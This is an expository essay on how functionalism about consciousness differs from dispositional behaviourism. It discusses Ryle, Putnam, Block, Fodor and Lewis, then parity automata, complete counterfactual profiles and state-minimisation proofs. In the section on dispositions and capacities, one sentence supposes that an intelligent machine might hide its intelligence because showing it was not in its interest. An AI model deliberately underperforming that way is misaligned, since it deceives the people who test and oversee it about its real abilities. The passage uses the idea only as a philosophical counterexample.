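# How functionalism about consciousness differs from behaviourism over actual and possible behaviour

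## What behaviourism and functionalism each say

Functionalism is a theory about what makes a mental state the kind of state it is. It holds that a pain is a pain because of its role, which consists of what causes it, what other mental states it leads to, and what behaviour it helps to produce. The role can be filled by nerve tissue or by something else. Behaviourism is an older family of views that ties the mind more directly to behaviour. Its philosophical forms hold that to speak of someone's pain or belief is to speak of what that person does or would do.

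Functionalism and behaviourism have much in common, and critics often complain that functionalism is just behaviourism in more technical vocabulary. The usual reply is that functionalism is about everything a system would do in each of its states, whereas behaviourism is only about what the system actually does. Whether this reply succeeds depends on which version of behaviourism is meant, because the word covers several quite different claims.

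Ned Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, presents philosophical functionalism, behaviourism and physicalism as rival answers to one question: what do all pains have in common that makes them pains? Physicalists say it is something physical, such as a type of brain state. Behaviourists say it is something behavioural, and functionalists say it is a causal role. All three can agree that each particular pain is an event in a brain, but they disagree about what makes that event a pain.

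### The varieties of behaviourism

Behaviourism began as a rule for psychologists. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, John B. Watson proposed in a 1913 manifesto that psychologists stop trying to study consciousness by introspection and study behaviour instead. B. F. Skinner later tightened the rule to exclude inner physiological processes as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on behaviourism classes methodological behaviourism as a normative theory about how scientists ought to proceed. Such a rule implies nothing about what pain is, so a psychologist could follow Watson's rule in the laboratory and still believe that pains are states of an immaterial soul. The more radical psychological behaviourists did make claims about the world. For example, Gallistel (1998), in *Behaviourism, methodological and scientific*, reports their claim that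 organisms have no innate principles to guide their learning. But that is a hypothesis about learning, which a functionalist can accept or reject.

A much bolder claim is that having a mental state is just behaving in a certain way, so that being in pain is wincing and groaning. In this crude form the view is hard to believe, since people can sit still with headaches. The most similar respectable view is an operational definition of intelligence that Block discusses in another paper, *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In the Turing Test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A crude operationalist defines being intelligent as passing this test when someone administers it. This definition is flawed because it makes the test infallible. Nobody could sensibly ask whether a system that failed was intelligent but had failed for some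 extraneous reason.

Block considers repairing the definition by identifying intelligence with a disposition instead of a performance, and by dropping the judge, whose gullibility ought not to matter. Intelligence, or at least the conversational kind, becomes the disposition to give sensible replies to a sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". The last phrase requires the system to be ready for what the questioner might have typed as well as what she did type. Block regards the repaired definition as a vast improvement, but still clearly behaviourist.

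Dispositional behaviourism is the view that to have a mental state is to be disposed to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances. The usual source is Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which explains dispositions through the example of brittle glass. A pane may be brittle and never break. To call it brittle is to say that if something strikes it, or had ever struck it, it "would fly, or have flown, into fragments". Ryle concludes that a thing has a disposition only in the sense that it would, or would be likely to, enter a particular state or change in a particular way if the right circumstances arose. Having the disposition does not itself put the thing in a special state, and nothing need be happening to it. On this account, brittleness is not a hidden condition of the glass that causes it to break. Later critics quote Ryle's conclusion against him.

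Mental dispositions show themselves in more varied ways than brittleness does. Ryle compares them with an animal's being gregarious, which could be spelled out only by an endless series of statements about what the animal would do in different situations. Belief is similar. A skater who says the ice will hold, but keeps to the edge of the pond and calls his children away from the middle, shows that he has doubts. A single action doesn't settle what dispositions someone has, since a drunkard may by luck make the one chess move that wrecks his opponent's plan. The spectators attribute the move to luck if most of his other moves break the rules, he would be unlikely to repeat it if the position recurred, and he could not explain why he made it. Ryle says they are trying to decide whether certain "could" and "would" propositions are true, and he describes the mind as the topic of "testable hypothetical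 and semi-hypothetical propositions".

The objection that behaviourism considers only what actually happens does not apply to Ryle, who had made unrealised possibilities central to his account by 1949.

The label "behaviourist" calls for some caution. Ryle allows a disposition to show itself covertly, in words heard in one's head or pictures in the mind's eye, which is hardly behaviour in the laboratory sense. The entry on *Gilbert Ryle* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the widespread view of him as a figure whose useful lessons later theories have absorbed a fundamental misapprehension. The logical positivists fit the textbook account no better, since Carl Hempel and Rudolf Carnap both included physical facts about the inside of the body. Sean Crawford's *The Myth of Logical Behaviourism and the Origins of the Identity Theory* returns to Hempel's 1935 essay, which textbooks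 treat as a founding statement of the idea that talk of mind translates into talk of behaviour. Hempel's conditions for verifying "Paul has a toothache" include what Paul says and how he gestures, but also his blood pressure and processes in his central nervous system. Carnap similarly took "Mr. A is now excited" to assert that Mr. A's body has a physical structure characterised by a disposition to react in specific ways to specific stimuli.

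Dispositional behaviourism is therefore tidier than what its supposed founders believed, but it is still the version worth arguing with because it is the strongest. Even critics of behaviourism accept that it includes possible behaviour. Crawford quotes Putnam, who set out to refute the doctrine in 1963 and described it as the view that mental events are built out of "actual and possible behaviour events".

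### Functionalism in its machine form

Functionalism keeps the dispositional behaviourist's if-then statements about behaviour but adds internal states to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a deliberately crude theory, on which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety, and, if no stronger desire gets in the way, wincing or moaning. On this theory, any creature in a state that plays this role is in pain. A certain kind of neural activity may play the role in humans, but a Martian made of silicon would also be in pain if it were in a different physical state that played the same role.

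Putnam gave the theory a more exact form. In *The nature of mental states* (1975), which first appeared in 1967, he proposed that pain is "a functional state of a whole organism" and explained the phrase using an abstract machine, the probabilistic automaton. Such a machine has a set of states and a machine table. For every combination of a state and a complete set of sensory inputs, the table gives the probability of each next state and of each motor output. (If all the probabilities are 0 or 1, the machine is deterministic.) The table does not describe what the states consist of, so Putnam says that it specifies them only "implicitly", through their connections with one another and with inputs and outputs.

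On Putnam's hypothesis, an organism can feel pain if a table of the right kind describes it. It is in pain when its inputs fall within a certain subset, roughly the signals of bodily damage to which it gives a high negative value. Putnam excluded organisms whose parts separately fit such a table, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single thing that feels pain. He offered the hypothesis as an empirical guess about what pain is, not as an account of what the word "pain" means, and he admitted that it was vague.

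Putnam observes in the paper that someone who knows which state a system is in, relative to such a table, knows a good deal about how it is likely to behave given various inputs, but not what the state is physically. A functional state therefore brings a set of behavioural dispositions with it, and the open question in the dispute with behaviourism is whether it brings anything more.

### A device with two states

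A machine with two states, Even and Odd, is enough to define the terms. It accepts two inputs, 0 and 1, and always displays its current state.

| State | Display | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | "even" | Even | Odd |
| Odd | "odd" | Odd | Even |

In *Canonical Functionalism*, Ryota Kanai and Shuqin Ma (2026) work through an example that leads to a machine with a state called Even. If it starts in that state, the machine keeps track of whether it has received an even or an odd number of 1s. In the encyclopaedia entry *What is functionalism?*, Block (1996) introduces functionalism with a very similar machine, which speaks its answer each time it receives an input.

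An input is whatever the device receives, here a 0 or a 1. An output is whatever it gives back, here the word on the display. A transition is the change from one state to the next under a given input, including cases in the table where the state stays the same. A run is the sequence the device actually goes through. For example, if someone starts the device in Even and enters 1, 0, 1, it passes through Even, Odd, Odd and Even, and the display shows "even", "odd", "odd", "even".

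The table also covers runs that did not take place. If the second input had been 1 instead of 0, the device would have returned to Even at that step and ended in Odd. A statement like this, about what would have happened under a condition that did not hold, is a counterfactual. Functionalists need counterfactuals, and Block shows why with a bucket of water. If someone shouts "one" at the bucket twice, one can, with some ingenuity, pair its physical condition at the first shout with one state of a parity machine, its condition at the second shout with the other state, and the heat it gives off or absorbs with the spoken answers. The bucket then matches the machine for the sequence that occurred, but it does not realise the machine, because nothing ensures that it would have gone into the appropriate state and produced the appropriate output if the shout had been "zero". A real parity machine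 has to satisfy every entry in the table, including those that are never tried.

The two views differ on what it is for the device to be in Even. A dispositional behaviourist can answer with a list of what the device would display: "even" if left alone, "odd" after a 1, "even" after two 1s, "odd" after a 1 and then a 0, and so on without end. A functionalist answer, adapted from Block's treatment of his own machine, is that to be in Even is to be in the first of two states such that the device displays "even" in the first and "odd" in the second, a 0 leaves it in its current state, and a 1 moves it to the other. Unlike the behaviourist's list, this answer is finite and refers to an inner organisation. Yet either answer is enough to work out every display the device would ever produce.

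### What "about consciousness" adds

Nobody thinks the parity device feels anything, and functionalists do not think that every machine table describes a mind. A functionalist theory also need not be about feeling. Philosophers commonly distinguish states that represent the world, such as beliefs and desires, from experiences that have a felt quality, such as pains and perceptions of colour. (The line is not sharp, and some philosophers think that thoughts have a feel of their own.) Someone could hold that a belief is whatever plays the role of that belief and still doubt that the felt quality of a toothache is determined by its role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports significant scepticism on this point. Functionalism about consciousness extends the theory to experiences, which are the harder case. It holds that whether a system has an experience, and what the experience is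 like, depends on functional organisation.

According to Kanai and Ma, functionalism implies that if a state of one system and a state of another would yield the same outputs after every possible finite series of future inputs, the two states are alike in every functional property that bears on consciousness. They mean this to cover whether the state is conscious, its level of consciousness, and the quality or content of the experience. If functionalism is right, a second parity device built from gears instead of transistors could not differ from the first in any of these respects. Kanai and Ma claim that a functionalist should look for consciousness in the structure that remains once internal states with the same future outputs count as one state. They do not claim to show which systems are conscious, or that functional organisation is enough for consciousness.

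Kanai and Ma's theory sorts states by the outputs they would lead to, but they write that this use of behavioural equivalence "should not be confused with behaviorism". They explain that the theory compares systems by a complete counterfactual profile, which covers what each system would do under every future interaction that the theory admits, rather than by what the systems have actually done or any finite record of stimuli and responses. They add that the resulting structure is "state-based and transition-sensitive", and so does more than catalogue outward behaviour.

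This rules out the idea that a mental state is a stretch of actual behaviour. Methodological behaviourism doesn't compete with functionalism, because it is a rule about evidence. Dispositional behaviourism is harder to rule out, because Ryle himself insisted on the contrast between actual and possible behaviour, and the parity device example has already shown how closely a list of "would" statements can match a table of states.

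A definition will not settle the dispute either. Block warns that "behaviourism" is a vague term, and that some definitions would include functionalism by accident. But he argues that an account of pain can hardly count as behaviourist if it allows for a system that feels no pain although its behaviour and dispositions match a sufferer's "in all possible circumstances". Kanai and Ma's commitment seems to rule out any such system, at least if "all possible circumstances" means all the interactions that their theory admits. They may still be able to distinguish their view from behaviourism by what they count as an interaction, or by what the states and transitions contribute. But the contrast between actual and possible behaviour is not enough to do so, and it is fair to ask which form of behaviourism their functionalism avoids.

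## Why functionalism puts internal states into the definition

Dispositional behaviourism still has defenders. Stout argues in *Behaviourism* that it may be true, though he admits that most philosophers think it obviously false. The classic arguments against it, published between 1957 and 1972, challenge the idea that each mental state has its own disposition to behave, which one could describe without mentioning any other.

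Such a disposition is necessary for pain if nobody can be in pain without it, and sufficient if everybody who has it is in pain. Some of the arguments count against only one of these claims, and a behaviourist who gives up one may still hope to keep the other.

### Wanting an ice cream cone

Block thinks the most influential argument against behaviourism is probably the one in Chisholm's *Perceiving* and Peter Geach's *Mental Acts*, both published in 1957. In Block's example, a behaviourist analyses wanting an ice cream cone as a set of dispositions, including the disposition to grasp a cone when somebody holds one out. But a man who wants a cone will grasp it only if he knows what it is. He will leave it alone if he takes it for a tube of axle grease offered as a joke, or if he would rather go without than owe the giver a favour.

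The behaviourist can add these conditions to the analysis, but that brings back words such as "knows" and "desires", which the analysis was meant to do without. Analysing those words in turn doesn't help, because what people do about their beliefs depends on what they want.

A disposition to take an ice cream cone is neither necessary nor sufficient for wanting one. The man who suspects axle grease wants a cone but has no disposition to take the one in front of him. Different combinations of mental states can also produce the same disposition. For example, someone who dislikes ice cream but is anxious to please her host will reach for the cone.

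Geach aimed his version at one of Ryle's own examples, as Place (1999) recounts in *Ryle's Behaviorism*. Ryle had written that a gardener who expects rain leaves the watering can in the toolshed, keeps his coat handy and beds out more seedlings. Geach replied that a gardener behaves this way if he wants the garden to do well, and that a disgruntled servant who hoped the garden would be ruined might expect rain just as firmly. He added the case of Dr Johnson, who did penance in Uttoxeter market-place and may have begun by standing bareheaded until the rain that threatened began to fall. Nobody would recognise this as expecting rain without knowing that Johnson wished to do penance.

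Place does not think Geach's objection refutes Ryle. He points out that physicists often need two dispositional properties to predict one outcome. By Ohm's law, the current in a conductor depends on both its resistance and the voltage across it, yet nobody concludes that resistance is not a disposition. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Geach has shown that beliefs are not dispositions. It is a weaker defence of the attempt to translate talk about the mind into talk about behaviour, because a physicist can say what voltage is without mentioning resistance, but the behaviourist has yet to say what the gardener's desire is without mentioning his beliefs.

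### Hidden pain and pretended pain

Putnam (1965) argued in *Brains and Behavior* that nothing about behaviour follows from the statement that someone is in pain alone, not even a claim about what the person would "normally" or "probably" do. He compared pain with polio. When doctors discovered the polio virus, they concluded that some patients who had shown every symptom had never had the disease. This did not change the meaning of "polio", because the word had always referred to whatever normally caused the symptoms. Putnam thought that pain is similarly the normal cause of winces and groans, and that a cause cannot be constructed out of its effects.

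To show that pain could exist without pain behaviour, Putnam imagines a community of "super-spartans". The adults have trained themselves for years, on principle, to suppress every involuntary sign of pain, such as wincing, screaming, sweating or clenching their fists. They admit to being in agony, but in a pleasant, even voice. A behaviourist could answer that their children still cry, so the species does have natural pain behaviour. Putnam therefore supposes that, after millions of years, the children are born with the adults' language and convictions and don't cry. Finally, he removes the verbal reports. The "super-super-spartans" of his "X-world" pretend not to know what pain is, while privately thinking that they can't stand another minute of it. If this story is coherent, pain does not require a disposition to pain behaviour.

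Putnam expected the objection that the story is untestable, since nobody could tell an X-worlder from someone who had never felt pain. He replied that this is true only if overt behaviour is the only evidence. Suppose scientists detect waves from human brains that a simple scheme decodes into people's unspoken thoughts, and the same scheme also yields coherent English when they apply it to waves from X-worlders' brains. It would then be reasonable to conclude that the X-worlders are in pain, just as it is reasonable to infer from the spectrum of sunlight that the sun contains cadmium, although nobody has heated cadmium there. Putnam allowed that later evidence might overturn the conclusion.

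His story does leave the behaviourist some room. At one point Putnam imagines converting a super-spartan to our ways, after which the man winces like anyone else and reports that his pains are no worse than before. But conversion is itself something that could happen to him. A full list of what he would do in all circumstances, including that one, would therefore differ from the list for a man who feels nothing. To block this reply, Putnam would have to stipulate that nothing anyone could do to an X-worlder would ever bring the pain out. Block's summary comes close to this, since he describes the super-super-spartans as lacking the dispositions by lawlike regularity. (Whether a disposition that something always masks is really absent is a further question.)

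Block also describes the opposite case, the perfect pretender, who feels no pain but is as reliably disposed to groan and wince as someone who does. This case shows that the disposition is not sufficient for pain. He considers examples of paralysis less important. A person paralysed by a drug such as curare may be in severe pain with none of the usual dispositions, and the same would be true of a brain in a vat. These examples count only against the claim that the dispositions are necessary for pain, because they give no reason to think that anyone could have the dispositions without the pain.

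### Many states behind one piece of behaviour

Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, turned the point about ice cream into a general argument that does not depend on what mental words mean. What an organism does, or is disposed to do, depends in a complicated way on its beliefs, desires, memories and current sensory inputs together. Behaviourism requires each type of mental state to have a description of behaviour that is true of an organism if and only if it is in that state. Block and Fodor think it enormously unlikely that such descriptions exist. Their argument therefore opposes both the claim that behavioural dispositions are necessary for being in a mental state and the claim that they are sufficient.

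A behaviourist might match each mental state with a long list of behaviours and dispositions, so that a creature is in pain if it shows any one on the list for pain. Block and Fodor see no reason to expect that list to differ from the list for rage, because almost any behaviour could become the conventional expression of almost any state. Even if the lists did differ, the match between state and list might be an accident rather than a law.

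The proposal also leads to a contradiction. Suppose that stamping one's foot sometimes expresses rage without pain and sometimes pain without rage. Stamping then has to appear on both lists. But each item on a list is supposed to be enough for the corresponding state, so anyone who stamps is both enraged and in pain, which contradicts the assumption. The behaviourist could avoid the contradiction by adding times and places to the items, but would then no longer have a general law.

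Block and Fodor mention a weaker behaviourism on which every statement about a mental state implies something about behaviour, but not the other way round. This version avoids the contradiction, but it still makes some behavioural disposition necessary for each mental state, so Putnam's super-super-spartans remain an objection to it.

### Defining the states together

Functionalists respond by defining mental states as a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. For a functionalist of Putnam's kind, believing that it will rain is a disposition to take an umbrella if one has seen the weather report and is also in the state of wanting to stay dry, rather than a disposition to take one after seeing the report.

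The example looks circular because it explains a belief by means of a want. David Lewis removed the circularity in 1972 with a technique he took from Frank Ramsey. One writes out the whole theory of the mind as one long sentence, including how states arise from inputs, lead to one another and produce behaviour. One then replaces each mental word with a variable and puts "there are states such that" at the front. The result, called a Ramsey sentence, contains no mental words.

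In *What is functionalism?*, Block applies the method to a parity machine even simpler than the device with two inputs. The parity machine takes only the input 1, has two states, S1 and S2, and starts in S1.

| State | Output on receiving 1 | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | "Odd" | S2 |
| S2 | "Even" | S1 |

The symbol ∃ means "there is", and here P and Q stand for properties that the machine might have. The definition of S1 is:

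x is in S1 if and only if ∃P ∃Q [

(if x is in P and receives 1, x emits "Odd" and moves to Q)

& (if x is in Q and receives 1, x emits "Even" and moves to P)

& x is in P ].

In words, a machine is in S1 if it has some property P that is related to some property Q as follows. When the machine has P, an input of 1 makes it emit "Odd" and switch from P to Q. When it has Q, an input of 1 makes it emit "Even" and switch from Q to P. The definition of S2 is the same except that it ends with "x is in Q". As with the bucket of water, the conditionals must hold even for inputs that never arrive.

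Neither "S1" nor "S2" appears on the right-hand side, so neither state has to be defined before the other. P and Q can be told apart only because the machine emits different words when it leaves them. If it emitted nothing, the same machines would satisfy both definitions. Block accordingly describes functional structures as "tacked down to reality only at the inputs and outputs".

The method works in the same way for mental states. Block uses a deliberately silly theory on which sitting on a tack causes pain, and pain causes anxiety and saying "ouch". To be in pain is then to be in a state P such that, for some other state Q, sitting on a tack causes P, and P causes both Q and "ouch". A serious theory T would have many mental terms, say n of them. If "pain" is the seventeenth, the definition is:

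x is in pain if and only if ∃F1 … ∃Fn [ T(F1, …, Fn, inputs, outputs) & x is in F17 ].

Wanting an ice cream cone is now easier to define. A toy theory could have two states, W and B. Hot weather tends to cause W, and seeing a cone tends to cause B. A person in both states takes the cone, but a person in only one does not. In this theory, to want a cone is to be in W. A realistic theory would need more variables, including one for reluctance to owe favours, but the definition would still contain no mental words.

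Functionalism fits the other cases too. A super-spartan's pain produces an urge to scream, which a stronger desire overrides. A perfect pretender winces from a desire to seem in pain, which has a different role from pain. A paralysed person's pain still causes distress and a wish for it to stop, so it counts as pain, provided the theory requires only that pain *tends* to cause wincing. Since the definition also includes the connections between states, Block and Fodor say that two mental states with no behavioural expression might still be distinct. Kanai and Ma treat states with the same future outputs as alike in every respect that bears on consciousness, so they cannot agree with this if outward behaviour is the only output that counts.

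Block and Fodor did not think the machine version of functionalism succeeded. A probabilistic automaton is in only one state at a time, whereas a person's behaviour may depend on both what she is feeling and what she is thinking at the same moment. They suggested that a better model would be several automata running in parallel and communicating. The Ramsey-Lewis definition avoids this difficulty because it allows one person to be in many of the states F1 to Fn at once.

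Another of their objections applies to any theory that defines all the states together. Suppose two people differ only in that one would most probably say "damn" on stubbing a toe and the other would say "darn". Their machine tables then give different outputs for the pain, so the two people have different types of pain. Any state that leads to the pain therefore differs between them too, as does any state that leads to that one. If every state can lead eventually to every other, two machines that differ anywhere have no states in common. Block concludes that functionalists need a coarser way to tell states apart than by reference to the whole theory. He is more hopeful about finding one for pain than for belief.

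### The commitment that Ryle refused

The Ramsey-Lewis definition describes the mind without mental vocabulary, which was one aim of behaviourism. But it does so by quantifying over internal states, which means asserting that they exist without specifying what they are. A machine in S1 already has some property P before the next input arrives. P may be a position of its gears or a pattern of charge in its circuits. Block calls such properties the realisations of S1, and says that this part of the definition "would not have delighted behaviorists".

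Ryle would certainly not have welcomed this, since he had used the example of brittle glass to deny that having a disposition puts a thing in any particular state.

Place traces Ryle's position to two assumptions and thinks both are false. The first is that only events can be causes, which excludes brittleness because it is not an event. The second is that if a dispositional statement implies something about what would happen, it implies nothing about what exists now. Against the first, Place argues that the glass would not have broken when the stone hit it if it had not been so brittle, so on a counterfactual account of causation the brittleness is one of the causes.

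Geach had made a related complaint. He imagined someone asking a physicist why he should look for an actual difference between magnetised and unmagnetised iron, when he could simply say that certain hypothetical statements are true of one and not the other. Geach thought the physicist would merely be impatient. Place defends Ryle on the grounds that Ryle was explaining what dispositional statements mean and left it to scientists to explain why they are true. If so, Ryle could have accepted that every disposition has some physical basis, while denying that we refer to that basis when we call someone vain or irritable.

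There is some evidence that Ryle would not have accepted it. His Oxford colleague Henry Price had written that some dispositions, particularly mental ones, might be ultimate, with no underlying state. The philosopher C. B. Martin, who had discussed the matter with Ryle in 1953, told Place in 1995 that Ryle agreed with Price. Martin was recalling this four decades later, and Place finds nothing in Ryle's published work that commits him to Price's view. A functionalist has to reject that view, because a system in which nothing realises P and Q is not in S1, whatever words it emits.

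Another reason to include real internal states is that people use mental states to explain patterns of behaviour. *Behaviourism, analytic* (Braddon-Mitchell 1998) gives the example of Brad, who tends to behave jealously at the slightest provocation. We might suppose that he does so because he feels jealous, and not because he is rehearsing for a play. But if his jealousy is just this tendency, it cannot cause the tendency, since nothing causes itself. If Place's point about brittleness is right, jealousy could cause each outburst, but that would not explain why Brad has the tendency. A functionalist can explain the tendency by the internal state that fills the role of jealousy.

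### Dispositions and capacities

It would be convenient if any mention of internal states were enough to make a theory functionalist. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block shows why it is not, by contrasting dispositions with capacities. As a first approximation, he specifies a disposition by a set of conditionals, perhaps infinitely many, of this form:

If input i occurs, the system emits output o.

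The conditionals for a capacity also mention an internal state:

If the system is in internal state s and input i occurs, the system emits output o.

A paralysed woman has no disposition to answer questions, but she may have the capacity, because she would answer if her nerves and muscles were working. Similarly, a machine with a blown fuse may have the capacity to do sums.

Block introduces the contrast because the standard objections are weaker against behaviourism about intelligence than against behaviourism about pain. An intelligent machine might hide its intelligence because it believed that acting intelligently was not in its interest, so a disposition to reply sensibly is not necessary for intelligence. But pretending perfectly to be intelligent would seem to require intelligence, so these objections leave open the possibility that the disposition is sufficient.

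If the behaviourist replaces "disposition" with "capacity", the objections to necessity also fail, because the machine that hides its intelligence and the intelligent person who is paralysed both have the capacity to reply sensibly.

Block argues that a behaviourist can mention internal states without giving up her theory, because she can describe them in physiological or functional terms instead of mental ones. He adds that the descriptions may be vague enough to keep the theory's behaviourist flavour, but not completely vague. If having a capacity meant only that one could possibly do something, Jimmy Carter would have the capacity to bear children, because surgeons might possibly have given him a womb. Ryle had also described his inquiry as one into "capacities, skills, habits, liabilities and bents". Block lets behaviourists appeal to capacities because he thinks their theory will fail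 anyway, and he argues for this with an imaginary machine that finds its replies by searching a store of sensible conversations.

The capacity conditionals don't describe how internal states lead to one another. For Block's parity machine, they would specify that the machine emits "Odd" if it is in S1 and receives a 1, and "Even" if it is in S2 and receives a 1. The machine table adds that the 1 also moves the machine from S1 to S2, or from S2 to S1. The Ramsey-Lewis definition needs these transitions because it identifies each state partly by what it leads to. A behaviourist who relies on capacities has to identify the states in some other way, for instance by asking a physiologist.

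She could also leave out the states and list what the machine would emit after every possible history of inputs, as a dispositional behaviourist can for the device with two inputs. The Chisholm-Geach argument works against a behaviourist who gives each mental state its own short list of responses, but it is much less clear that it works against a list this complete.

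## Actual behaviour, observed samples and the complete profile

What Kanai and Ma call a complete counterfactual profile lists what a device would emit after every possible history of inputs. Most of those histories will never occur, so the profile is not a record of what the device has done. The parity device with two inputs is simple enough to show how much more the profile covers than a single run or a finite sample.

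### One run, and a device that replays it

In the run described earlier, the parity device started in Even, received 1, 0, 1 and showed "even", "odd", "odd", "even". Suppose a second device, a trace player, has those four words stored on a strip. It shows the first word at the start and moves to the next whenever it receives an input, whether 0 or 1. Once it reaches the last word, it stays there. If the inputs are 1, 0, 1, the player's display matches the parity device's at every step. But if the first input is 0, the player shows "odd" while the parity device still shows "even".

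The parity device changes its display when it receives a 1 and keeps it when it receives a 0, so the player's list of four displays, which begins with "even", matches the device on only one of the eight possible sequences of three inputs. Of the 15 possible histories of up to three inputs, the player shows the correct word after eight, which is about what guessing would achieve.

Some counterfactuals are true of the player too. For example, if the first input had been 0, it would have shown "odd". But its display depends only on how many inputs it has received, whereas the parity device's display depends on which inputs they were.

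A theory that identified a state with a stretch of actual behaviour would have to treat the two devices alike whenever the inputs happened to be 1, 0, 1. Functionalists rule this out for the same reason that Block ruled out the bucket of water. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, write the requirement into their definition of what it is for a physical system to implement a computation. The system's physical states have to correspond to the computational states across all the inputs and perturbations that the computation covers, "not merely along a single realized run". Otherwise anyone could take a recording of what a system did and read a correspondence off it afterwards, which they call "a cheap trick". (Whether a brain that merely replayed its own recorded activity would have the original experience is a harder matter than whether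 the player computes parity.)

### Adding more observations

An observed sample is a finite set of input-output pairs recorded from a system. A single run supplies a small sample. In the example, this sample contains four pairs, which give the display at the start and after the histories 1, 10 and 101. Unlike the run, the sample leaves out the states that the device passed through, but a tester can extend it to inputs that the run did not include.

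To do so, the tester has to get back to the starting point. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Automata, experiments with* distinguishes a simple experiment, which feeds a machine one sequence of inputs, from a multiple experiment, which uses several. A multiple experiment usually requires more than one copy of the machine or some way of resetting it. In both kinds, the experimenter may fix all the inputs beforehand or choose each one based on the outputs so far.

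Nobody can return a person to the moment before she heard a question and ask her a different one, so everything psychologists record from one person comes from a single continuous history.

The parity device is easier to study. Suppose a tester resets it to Even before each trial and records the display after every history of up to three inputs. There are 15 such histories: one with no inputs, two with one, four with two and eight with three. This sample is enough to rule out the trace player, which shows the wrong word after a single 0.

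The sample does not include the display after any history of four inputs. There are 16 such histories, and each could lead to either word, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to fill in their results, only one of which matches the parity device.

Most of the others are bizarre, and a tester who had seen the first 15 results would be sensible to bet on parity. The number shows only that those results don't entail the next one. But some of the rivals are fairly ordinary machines. One is a sticking device, with a catch that jams when the device receives its third 1, so that it always shows "odd" from then on. Its four states, C0 to C3, count the 1s.

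| State | Display | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | "even" | C0 | C1 |
| C1 | "odd" | C1 | C2 |
| C2 | "even" | C2 | C3 |
| C3 | "odd" | C3 | C3 |

If the sticking device starts in C0, it gives the same 15 results as the parity device. It also matches the parity device after 15 of the 16 histories of four inputs. The exception is 1111, after which the parity device shows "even" and the sticking device shows "odd". The next table compares all three devices on a few histories.

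| Input history | Parity device | Sticking device | Trace player |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | "even" | "even" | "even" |
| 1 | "odd" | "odd" | "odd" |
| 10 | "odd" | "odd" | "odd" |
| 101 | "even" | "even" | "even" |
| 0 | "even" | "even" | "odd" |
| 1111 | "even" | "odd" | "even" |

The first four rows come from the original run and don't distinguish any of the devices. The fifth row, which is in the larger sample, distinguishes the player from the other two. The parity device and the sticking device differ only outside that sample.

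### The complete profile

The complete profile of a system gives the output that it would produce after every possible finite input history, whether or not that history ever occurs. Kanai and Ma write I for the set of inputs, O for the set of outputs, and I\* for the set of all finite input histories. This set includes the empty history, ε, in which the system has received no input. The profile is a function that assigns an output to each history:

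B : I\* → O

For the parity device, I contains 0 and 1, and O contains "even" and "odd". For any history w, B(w) is "even" when w contains an even number of 1s, and "odd" otherwise. Each history is finite, but there is no longest one, so the profile covers infinitely many cases, though this short rule describes them all.

The machine table is enough to work out the profile. Let o(x) be the display in state x, and let δ(x, i) be the state that follows x after input i. Kanai and Ma extend δ from single inputs to whole histories with two equations:

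δ\*(x, ε) = x

δ\*(x, wi) = δ(δ\*(x, w), i)

The first equation means that a device with no further input stays where it is. The second means that, to find the state after a history w followed by one more input i, one finds the state after w and then looks up i in the table. If the device starts in state x₀, its profile is:

B(w) = o(δ\*(x₀, w))

For the history 101, the parity device goes from Even to Odd, stays in Odd, and returns to Even. B(101) is therefore "even".

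This formula gives only the last display for each history, but the profile still includes the earlier displays because each stage of a history is itself a shorter history. For example, the displays from the original run are B(ε), B(1), B(10) and B(101). The profile therefore contains the outputs of every possible run and every sample that anyone could correctly record by starting the device in the same state.

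The complete profile does not show which history took place, if any did. A parity device that has never been used has the same complete profile as one in daily use. The profile also contains no internal states, although the calculation just given used them. Different machines can therefore share a profile. For example, one may have extra states that could be merged without affecting the display.

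The definition idealises by assuming a deterministic system and ignoring wear. A probabilistic automaton of Putnam's kind would need a profile that gave the probabilities of different outputs. A real parity device would break down long before anyone had entered a trillion 1s, which makes it more like a sticking device with an extremely late fault. When we say that it has the parity profile, we are describing what it would do if its parts kept working as they do now.

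### What tests can settle when the number of states is limited

Finite testing can establish an infinite profile when the tester knows that the device has no more than a certain number of states. The mathematics goes back to Edward F. Moore, who in 1956 studied what an experimenter can learn about a machine from its inputs and outputs alone.

The method first groups states by their present display. It then splits any group whose members would show different displays after some single input, then any group whose members would differ after some history of two inputs, and so on. Two states end up in different groups if and only if some history would make their displays differ.

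To illustrate this, we can put the two states of the parity device and the four states of the sticking device into a single collection.

| Longest history considered | Groups |
|---|---|
| 0 inputs | {Even, C0, C2}, {Odd, C1, C3} |
| 1 input | {Even, C0, C2}, {Odd, C1}, {C3} |
| 2 inputs | {Even, C0}, {C2}, {Odd, C1}, {C3} |
| 3 inputs | {Even, C0}, {C2}, {Odd}, {C1}, {C3} |
| 4 inputs | {Even}, {C0}, {C2}, {Odd}, {C1}, {C3} |

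At first Odd, C1 and C3 look alike because they all display "odd". A further 1 changes the display to "even" in Odd and C1 but not in C3, so C3 separates from the other two. C2 then separates from Even and C0 because a 1 moves only C2 to C3. In the next step C1 separates from Odd because a 1 moves C1, but not Odd, to C2. Even and C0, the states in which the two devices start, separate only in the last step, because their displays differ after the history 1111.

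The splitting cannot go on for long. Two states stay in the same group only if they have the same display and each input takes them to states that were grouped together at the previous step. If a step splits nothing, the process has finished, because the next step would apply the same test to the same groups.

Suppose the collection has N states. If they all have the same display, no history will ever separate them. Otherwise they start in at least two groups, and each step adds at least one more until the process stops. There can't be more than N groups, so at most N − 2 steps can split anything. Any two states that would ever differ must therefore differ after some history of at most N − 2 inputs. In the example N is 6, and telling Even from C0 does take four inputs.

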